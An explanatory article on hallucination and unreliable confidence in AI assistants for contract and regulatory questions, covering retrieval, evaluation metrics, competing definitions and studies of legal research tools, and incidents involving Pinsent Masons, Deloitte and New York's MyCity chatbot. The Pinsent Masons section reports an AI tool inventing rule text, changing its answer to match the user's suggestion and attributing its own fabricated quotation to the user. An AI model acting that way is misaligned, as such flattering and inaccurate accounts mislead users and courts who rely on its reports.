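# Hallucination and Unreliable Confidence in AI Assistants That Answer Contract and Regulatory Questions

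## How an assistant answers a contract or compliance question

Lawyers, compliance officers and purchasing managers increasingly ask AI assistants about contracts and regulations. These programs, which vendors often call "copilots", use a large language model to answer in ordinary prose, usually from documents that the user or the firm supplies. A user might ask whether a supply contract renews automatically, or whether a bank must tell its regulator about a system outage. Many of the answers are right, but some make false claims or cite a source that does not support them, which researchers call hallucination. Others leave out the clause that mattered. Wrong answers can sound as confident as right ones, so the wording may not alert the reader to a problem.

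The share of Texas attorneys who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas in *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common use, at 53%, and users named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, about twice as often as the leading specialist legal product. Financial firms are more cautious with this kind of work. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 12% of surveyed firms had fully deployed AI in legal work and another 31% were piloting or developing it. For regulatory compliance, the shares were 14% and 27%. These figures cover all types of AI, not only language models. In the same survey, 70% of financial firms named hallucination and unreliable output as a top risk.

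### What the model does when it writes

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts a vast body of existing writing well. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and can run searches along the way, but they generate this reasoning one token at a time too.

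No step in that procedure compares a sentence with the law. True sentences tend to be probable, because much of the training text is true and later training favours correct answers, but this tendency is weaker on subjects with little training text. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US school segregation case. With no documents to consult, the model answers from what it learned in training (closed-book answering). The training data may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, but the model can still produce a realistic-looking year, because a year normally follows the words "was decided in".

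A wrong answer to a legal question can read just like a correct one. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk et al., 2024) includes two answers to the question of when a party's duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit ends. In one, the duty lasts until the lawsuit is over or until the party no longer has reason to expect one. The other is identical except that the second condition is "when the party files a motion to dismiss". A reader without the source text would have no way to choose between them. Such a motion asks the court to throw out a case, usually near the start, so a client who followed the second answer might begin destroying evidence while the lawsuit was still under way. The researchers, who work for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, planted the error by having a model make subtle changes to a sound answer, so the pair is not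 evidence of how often such errors occur.

### "Does this supply contract renew automatically?"

Suppose the contract is forty pages long. Clause 3 sets an initial term of two years, after which the contract renews for a year at a time unless either side gives ninety days' written notice. A schedule near the end excludes one product line from renewal.

The assistant first converts the file to plain text. Errors can arise at this step, before the model has done anything, if a scanned page comes out garbled or the file is outdated. For example, if the parties signed an amendment and someone saved it in another folder, the model will accurately describe terms that no longer apply.

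Next the software builds the prompt, the text that the model will continue, from standing instructions, the whole contract and the question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this kind of prompt in *ContractEval*, a test of 19 language models on 102 real commercial contracts. The longest contract ran to about 300,000 characters, so the researchers chose only models with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of at least 128,000 tokens. They told each model to act as a junior legal assistant and return only the sentences that answer the question, or the phrase "no related clause" if there were none. In one contract, the right answer on renewal was a sentence saying that the term "shall automatically renew for consecutive periods of two (2) years each".

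The model then writes its answer, and it can make several errors even with the full text in its context. It may miss the renewal clause, particularly if the drafter wrote that the agreement "continues in force for further periods" instead of using the word "renew". It may misread a clause that lets the buyer renew as one that renews the contract automatically. It may find clause 3 but miss the exception in the schedule thirty pages later, so that the answer is correct for most of the products but wrong for the one the buyer cares about. If the contract has no renewal clause, the model may invent one, complete with a clause number. Renewal clauses are common in supply contracts, so a sentence describing one is a likely continuation even when the contract has none.

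### "Must our firm notify the regulator of this outage?"

Here the governing text will not fit in the prompt. A UK financial firm must follow the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial services, and perhaps other rulebooks and statutes. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model uses them to write the answer. Magesh and colleagues describe this as letting the model work with an open book.

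In a typical system, software splits the rulebook into passages in advance and converts each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and puts them in the prompt with the question. Some systems also run a keyword search or filter the results before passing them to the model.

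The FCA's guidance page *Reporting operational incidents* gives an idea of the range of rules the search should find. Principle 11 requires a firm to tell the FCA anything about itself that the regulator could reasonably expect to be told. A chapter of the FCA's supervision manual, SUP 15.3, adds rules and guidance on what this covers. Firms that provide payment services must also report major incidents, with directions in SUP 15.14. A firm that the Prudential Regulation Authority also supervises must inform that authority too. If the outage involved a data breach, the firm may have to report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

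A search by similarity can easily miss one of these. Principle 11 contains no word like "outage", and SUP 15.14 may not come up if a payments firm does not mention payments in its question. The software may also find the wrong passage. *Looking Ahead* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act among the regimes that can apply to the same firm alongside the UK's incident rules. That act deals at length with technology failures, so its wording may be closer to the question than the UK rule's, even when the act does not cover the firm. Magesh and colleagues note more generally that relevance in law does not depend on text alone, since a passage can match the question closely but belong to another jurisdiction or year, or apply only under conditions that the user's case does not meet.

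The year matters at present because the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) contains new incident-reporting rules that became final on 18 March 2026 but apply only from 18 March 2027. Until then, an up-to-date collection contains both the current rules and rules that are not yet in force. Under the current rules, a firm reports an incident that it considers material, and one indicator is that its IT systems are unavailable. Under the new rules, it will report an incident that poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, a risk to the safety and soundness of the firm or other market participants, or a risk to market stability, integrity or confidence. The same outage could call for a report in December 2026 and fall below all three thresholds the following April. An assistant would get the December question wrong if it simply preferred the most recent document, and the April question wrong if its collection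 had not been updated.

A model can misread a passage even when the right one is in its prompt. For example, the FCA warns that its list of indicators is not exhaustive, so a model that treats the list as a complete test has misread it. Exceptions are at particular risk because, as Magesh and colleagues explain, a model may have trained on far more text about the general rule than about the special case, and may follow its training over the passage in the prompt. If it does, the payments firm gets an answer meant for firms in general.

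Finally, the citation can be wrong. The model generates a reference such as "SUP 15.14" the same way it generates any other text, so it can write one that does not exist unless the software checks it against the collection. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's research assistant had described a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that does not exist, even though the product had a legal database to search. An answer with a real citation can also be wrong. LexisNexis's assistant linked to a real case to support an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

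### Why the two kinds of question differ

A contract is roughly self-contained, so the answer to the renewal question is either in its text or, very often, absent. About 70% of the question-and-contract pairs that Liu and colleagues used had no relevant clause, so the right reply was some version of "the contract does not say". A model that has the whole text in its prompt can at least give that reply. Some contracts incorporate other documents by reference, and statutes can override their terms, but a lawyer can usually name the extra documents and add them to the prompt.

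The absence of a provision is much weaker evidence when an assistant has searched a rulebook rather than read all of it. If it retrieves ten passages and none of them requires a report, the rulebook may contain no such duty, or the search may have missed it, and the passages don't show which. Lawyers who review contracts by the thousand have the same problem, because their software also has to search before the model processes any text.

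Regulatory questions also depend on facts that are not in any rulebook. Whether "our firm" must notify depends on what the firm is licensed to do, how many customers lost service and whether data leaked. The assistant has to ask for these facts or assume them. There must also be a judgement on whether the incident was material, which the FCA leaves to the firm in the first instance. Two competent compliance officers would be much more likely to disagree about whether a two-hour outage on a Sunday night was material than about whether clause 3 contains the word "automatically".

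### Counting right and wrong answers

Studies of these tools use a few standard measures, which can give conflicting results. The table below uses invented counts for 100 contract questions, with the same proportion lacking a relevant clause as in *ContractEval*. As in that study, an answer counts as a hit only if it includes all of the relevant text, so a clause quoted without its final proviso counts as missed.

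| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract has a relevant clause | 21 (true positives: quotes it in full) | 9 (false negatives: finds nothing, or only part) | 30 |
| Contract has no relevant clause | 56 (true negatives: answers "no related clause") | 14 (false positives: offers a clause anyway) | 70 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 77 of 100, or 77%. Precision is the share of the assistant's positive findings that are right. It offered a clause in full 21 times where there was one and offered something 14 times where there was none, which gives 21 of 35, or 60%. Recall is the share of the clauses really there that it found: 21 of 30, or 70%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number,

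F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.65. This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two, so an assistant cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

Accuracy alone can make a useless tool look good. A program that answered "no related clause" to every question would be right 70% of the time but would never find a clause, so its recall and F1 would be zero. A program that pasted the entire contract in reply to every question would have perfect recall, 30% precision and an F1 of 0.46. Liu and colleagues guard against this by also measuring how closely the quoted text matches the right text. They also report F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. The extra weight makes sense for a buyer's lawyer, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read, while a missed renewal clause can commit the buyer to another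 two years of the contract. F1 leaves out true negatives, so an assistant gets no direct credit for correctly reporting that a contract has no related clause, which is the right answer to most of these questions.

Recall and precision can be calculated the same way for the search step in RAG, using passages instead of clauses. Suppose four provisions are relevant to the outage, and the search returns ten passages that include three of them. Recall is 75% and precision is 30%. A model that reads well can ignore the seven irrelevant passages, but it can't use the fourth provision because the search didn't return it. If that provision covers payment services, the firm may rely on an answer that describes all ten passages correctly and still fail to make a report that the law requires.

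## What counts as a hallucination in a legal answer

Vendors, courts and researchers use the word "hallucination" for different errors. Magesh and colleagues describe a 2024 interview in which an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. In a December 2023 press release, the company had applied the word to any response that sounds plausible but is completely false, and a later Thomson Reuters article refers to false "facts". According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), courts tend to separate fake cases and quotations from trickier "inaccuracies", such as misstatements of what a real case says. A tool that never invents a case can still misstate the law, so readers need to know which errors a hallucination rate counts in order to interpret it.

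### Correct, and supported by the source

Magesh and colleagues judge an answer on correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant to the question, and incorrect if anything in it is false. They record a refusal if the assistant declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant.

The researchers then check the citations in correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key claims refer to legal documents that support them and apply to the question. It is misgrounded if it cites a document that does not support the claim or does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. A hallucination is an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. In the researchers' example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised that right, and misgrounded if it cites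 *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucination |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

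Computer scientists often use "grounded" more loosely, to describe an answer that follows whatever documents the software supplied. Suppose only UK rules apply to a firm, but a search returns the EU's resilience act and the model summarises it faithfully. The answer is grounded in this looser sense, even though a lawyer would call it misgrounded. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a high groundedness score for a system that keeps finding the wrong law.

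For contracts, the looser sense is closer to what the user needs. Magesh and colleagues say that a study of contract analysis should measure faithfulness to the text in the prompt rather than to facts about the world, because the contract is the authority. By that measure, a faithful answer from an out-of-date file is not a hallucination, even though it is wrong.

### Five errors that are easy to confuse

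The best-known error is invented authority. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of false legal citations, gives the example of "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a nonexistent case that a litigant without a lawyer cited to a federal court in Nevada. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch this kind of error by looking up the case.

It takes longer to discover that a real authority does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues received an answer from Westlaw's assistant that cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as establishing that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as the return of part of the loan money. The case is real and on the right subject, but the Court held the opposite, and a reader has to read and understand the decision to find that out. *How Can AI Augment Access to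 Justice?* (2025) reports that a public defender had met the same problem in both the Westlaw and Lexis assistants, which produced reasonable-sounding text with citations to cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

The law may also have changed since the source appeared. LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, said that a California rule lets police search a car for a driver's identification. It cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule. Even an accurate summary of the older case would have given the user the wrong answer.

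Sometimes the error begins with a false premise in the user's question. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on questions, including one that asked how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, and the right response is to say so, but many of the systems accepted premises like this one and based their answers on them.

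Finally, an answer can be true and properly cited but incomplete, as when the assistant tells a payments firm about Principle 11 but not about the separate report it may owe under SUP 15.14. Magesh and colleagues would mark this answer correct, because they treat a partly correct answer as correct if nothing in it is false. They use "incomplete" to mean a refusal or an answer without citations. Their accuracy figures can therefore include answers that leave out a duty or an exception.

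### Hard cases

A correct answer with a wrong citation is arguably a hallucination, because the citation is itself a false claim. If an assistant correctly says that a contract renews but cites clause 4 instead of clause 3, a careful reader who finds nothing about renewal in clause 4 cannot tell whether the citation or the answer is wrong. The argument against counting it is that a buyer who only wants to know whether the contract renews loses nothing from the error.

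Citations can go wrong in smaller ways too. The classification by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson includes wrong page numbers and quotations with a word or two changed, even if the meaning stays the same. In a court filing, such a change is mostly a matter of accuracy and candour. Changing a word in a contract may alter the obligation. For example, lawyers distinguish "best endeavours" from "reasonable endeavours", and a paraphrase may replace one with the other.

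A harder problem arises when an assistant correctly states a real and relevant rule that does not govern the user's case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit in ordinary civil cases. The next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The source does say 30 days, so a check that compares the cited sentence with the source would find no error. A user who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

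Taranukhin and Shwartz conclude that a legal answer should be tested by whether the law "warrants" each claim that could affect what the user does. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the user's situation and be current on the relevant date. It must also have the legal force that the answer gives it, which matters in compliance work because an assistant may present a regulator's guidance as a binding rule. In the two-axis scheme, most failures to meet these conditions would already count as incorrect or misgrounded if the grader noticed them, so the longer list mainly helps graders notice them. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 short answers they had written themselves, so the trial shows that people can apply the labels but not how often real assistants fail.

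Ambiguous clauses are the hardest to classify. Suppose a contract requires ninety days' written notice to stop a renewal, but doesn't say whether notice takes effect when the buyer posts the letter or when the supplier receives it. The buyer posts the letter 91 days before the renewal date, and it arrives three days later. If an assistant says "your notice was in time", some lawyers would defend that reading, so it would be odd to call it a hallucination. But if the assistant says the contract settles the point, that is false whichever reading a court would prefer. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose an "unsettled" label for such questions, with credit for pointing out the disagreement and a penalty for presenting one side as settled law.

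A cautious answer can also be a hallucination. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI answered that a federal appeals court had not definitively ruled on the test for a type of employment claim. A recent decision of that court controlled the question, and the rulings that seemed to conflict with it were older ones from lower courts. The researchers coded the answer as a hallucination because it falsely claimed that the law was unsettled.

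### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues applied their definition to three commercial products and, for comparison, to OpenAI's GPT-4. They preregistered the study by filing the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later drop any that gave inconvenient results. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including 20 from a commercial bar exam course. Another 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty were simple questions of fact, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

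Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh conversation. GPT-4 had no documents to consult, and they instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Three people with legal expertise then graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who knew only the written criteria, regraded 48 of them and agreed on 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good for a task like this, but about one label in seven still depended on who was grading.

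| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column is the hallucinated share divided by the share of answers that were not incomplete. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview in an online legal technology journal. All three products hallucinated less often than that overall. With about 200 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be due to chance.

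Of the three, Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, is the most like an in-house compliance assistant. It searches some 90,000 practical guides and other resources that the company's lawyers have written or selected, rather than statutes and cases, much as a bank's internal tool might search policy manuals and guidance notes. Its 17% hallucination rate looks as good as that of Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it did give a definite answer, it was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time, and the researchers found its responses not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

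The products also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of Westlaw's hallucinations, in 61% of cases, often when it had retrieved suitable documents. One answer attributed a position to the court when the court was only describing the defendant's argument. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer with more claims has more chances to include a false one.

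A safeguard can reduce the number of bad citations without improving the answer. Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case and cited nothing for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw's own database flags as bad law, while leaving the stated rule in place. If so, the reader would lose the one clue that the rule was wrong.

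The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and say the error rates they report are not estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. Lawyers who ask easier questions would presumably see fewer errors. The study tested whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as some vendors claimed.

### The dispute over "hallucination-free" products

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues argue that the LexisNexis claim could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be hallucination-free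 by that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

Both companies disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate and that it would welcome working with the researchers on benchmarks. The first version of the study was weakened by covering Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research assistant. However, Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the assistant and granted it only after the first results came out. The article also quotes the legal technology blog Legal AI World, which complained that the vendors pointed to internal data they had not made public.

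The vendors' best objection is that the tested products are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant soon after the tests, then a new product, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released its current version of CoCounsel in August 2025. The 2024 percentages are weak evidence of how often these newer tools err, but they are fair evidence about the marketing, because the vendors made their claims about the products tested. LexisNexis later worded its promise more carefully, as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In April 2026, a US appeals court noted that real citations are not enough when it found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel.

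### Newer models and newer tests

The highest hallucination rates that articles still quote are even older. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US court cases. LLRX reports the hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. These models are several generations out of date and had to answer from memory.

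Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in legal databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase.

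These rates are a lower bound because the study counted only citations to cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match, not real cases with invented holdings. The rates are also per citation, and a document usually has several. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 49% chance at 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to check. However, the newest model in the study is now about a year old, and the study did not test its successors, which may have improved.

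*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, gives some reason to think that the best models rarely invent citations to legislation. It checked only whether the statute sections that models cited from memory exist. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while some small open models invented around a fifth. The type of source may partly explain the contrast with the ChatGPT study, since a national statute book is far smaller than the body of US case law and its main provisions appear in many more texts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), graders found hallucinations in 66.9% of references to precedents but only 14.8% of references to laws. This is mildly good news for compliance departments, whose questions are mostly about written rules, but a model can still cite a real section that does not support its claim.

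There is less evidence on products that companies use. *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations* (Munir, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) tested five assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, on 50 legal questions between December 2024 and April 2025.

| Assistant | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Copilot | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | 20% | 30% |
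| Llama 3 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

With 50 questions, 26% for Copilot is 13 answers and 20% for Lexis+ AI is 10. A difference of three answers is too small to show that a specialist product is safer than Copilot, especially since the article does not report whether different graders agreed. The gap between Lexis+ AI and ChatGPT-4 is more convincing.

By mid-2025 even that gap may have closed for assistants that can search the web. LLRX describes a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy. Three specialist legal products (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) scored between 78% and 81%, and human lawyers scored 69%. Westlaw and Lexis were not among these products, so the result does not settle the argument about them. An accuracy score also does not distinguish false answers from merely incomplete ones.

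Studies have reached different results on questions that contain false premises. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the premise, and that accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other type. Munir and colleagues saw more hallucinations when a question contained an error. Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, and a system using GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 8 of its 26 answers, about twice its rate on general questions. The results may differ because some false premises were more obvious than others. A model can easily reject a question's premise about the theft of sunlight, but a public registry for data protection assessments is harder to reject because it sounds like something the EU might require.

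### Ten answers, three rates

The table below applies three definitions of hallucination to the same ten hypothetical answers. The narrow definition, which some vendors have used, counts only sources that do not exist. The middle, two-axis definition counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. The broad definition also counts correct claims with no source, missing duties or exceptions, and open questions presented as settled.

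| Answer | Narrow | Two-axis | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites the right contract clause | No | No | No |
| Correct, cites the right FCA rule | No | No | No |
| Says that it cannot answer | No | No | No |
| Correct, cites nothing | No | No | Yes |
| States one reporting duty correctly, leaves out another | No | No | Yes |
| Gives one defensible reading of a clause as the only one | No | No | Yes |
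| Correct, cites a real clause on another subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a rule that starts next March as current law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the user's mistaken premise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a rule that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 40% | 70% |

A vendor could advertise this assistant as 90% free of hallucinations and a critic could say it fails 70% of the time, and both would have counted correctly. Some graders would move the ambiguous clause into the middle column, which would make that rate 50%.

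Hallucination rates for the same set of answers can vary widely depending on what is counted. Das and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and compared them with reference texts. For one system that used GPT-5 on 149 questions about the GDPR, 36.2% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support, while 5.3% contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted. Of the individual claims, 5.6% were contradicted or unsupported, and 1.5% were contradicted. An answer contained nine or ten claims on average, so a small share of contradicted or unsupported claims affected more than a third of the answers.

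The definition may not account for the whole difference. For another GPT-5 system, tested on questions about a national civil code, the stricter count, which covers only contradicted claims, was higher than the broader one, at 16.6% of answers against 8.3%. If both counts used the same labels, the broader one would include every contradicted claim and could not be lower. The two measures probably differ in how they check claims as well as in what they count.

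For a company choosing an assistant, the two-axis rate is probably the most useful single figure, if it is reported with the share of incomplete answers and a separate count of omissions. The broad definition combines omissions and false statements in one number, although they require different checks. A reader can check a false statement against the source it cites, but finding an omission requires reading the contract or rulebook itself.

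## Failures that reached clients, courts and the public

Unlike researchers who test legal assistants, people who use them at work often don't check every answer, and some wrong answers reach a court, a client or the public. The most detailed record of how this happens comes from the law firm Pinsent Masons, which gave a judge 59 pages of one solicitor's exchanges with an AI tool.

### The invented insolvency rule

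*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Judge Mullen, 2026) concerns a routine application to the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement because he was changing firms. The applicants' draft order also gave him "release", which would free him from liability for his work as a liquidator. On 20 March 2026 the court asked Pinsent Masons what power the court had to order the release.

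A recently qualified solicitor put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool first cited rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about access to court files. When the solicitor suggested rule 12.37, the tool's answer changed to match, with the added claim that paragraph 5 expressly covered release. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, the tool produced a provision with two sub-paragraphs in the style of the real rules. Those words appear nowhere in the rules, and the real paragraph 5 is about who may apply when one of the outgoing practitioners is an administrator.

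The answer included a warning that the tool was "not fully confident" of the exact wording, with a recommendation to check it on the government's legislation website. But it also included an assurance that the substance was as described. The warning was therefore about the wrong problem, and a reader who believed it would have expected at most a small error in the wording.

The solicitor sent the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power without finding one, but she assumed that the solicitor had succeeded. The partner in charge assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the letter looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. As far as the judge could tell, none of the three looked up the rule.

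Shortly before sending the letter, the solicitor again asked the tool for the exact text of the rule. The tool tried to look up the rule and failed. In its next reply, it attributed the quotation to the solicitor's message, although the tool had written the quotation ten days earlier. The solicitor removed the quotation marks, left in the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter.

Judge Mullen, who had used that chapter of the rules before, was surprised to read of such a clear power, checked, and found that it did not exist. When the court asked where the words came from, the solicitor asked the tool again, and it now attributed them to paragraph 8. The tool correctly reported that the words were not in rule 12.37 only after the solicitor pasted in the whole rule, and it advised the firm to admit this. But the solicitor then asked it to draft an explanation of why the first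 letter had mentioned paragraph 5, and the firm wrote to the court that the words were a "summary conclusion" from several provisions. The judge found that letter misleading too.

Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. In May 2026 the judge publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, and left the regulator to investigate whether the junior solicitor had acted honestly. The clients hired new lawyers and got their transfer. The firm already had an AI policy that warned of hallucinations and required staff to check all output.

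### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The report was 237 pages long and cost A$440,000, according to the Associated Press (2025). The department published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a law professor at the same university with a book Rudge had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge.

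Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that AI had a fairly minor role in Deloitte's report. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. A model that has to supply a missing title or page number can easily make one up. According to a journalist's enquiry in the released papers, the report also cited a real article about conditions on welfare payments under a false title, and used it to justify a point about software design.

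Deloitte staff apologised for what they called poorly transcribed references. In September 2025 the department's deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had not told the department that AI was a likely cause of the errors, although Deloitte had discussed its use of AI in a letter to Australia's finance department. She demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed to repay it.

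Deloitte said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. If so, the nonexistent works never supported them. Rudge called such references "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian government.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave its answers straight to the public, whereas Pinsent Masons and Deloitte had professionals who could have caught the errors. The city launched the chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with local rules, and promised "trusted information" from about 2,000 web pages, according to THE CITY (2024), a non-profit newsroom.

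Reporters from the news outlets THE CITY and The Markup tested the chatbot in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes some of the results. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed a question about the minimum wage.

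At a panel discussion, New York City's small business commissioner mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup (2024). *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the city kept its own chatbot online even after the errors became public. The city strengthened the disclaimer, telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. Business owners were therefore left to check the answers themselves, although they were presumably asking because they did not know the rules.

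The chatbot was still unreliable in 2025. Auditors asked it about business waste and it said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

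### A road contract and a tax demand

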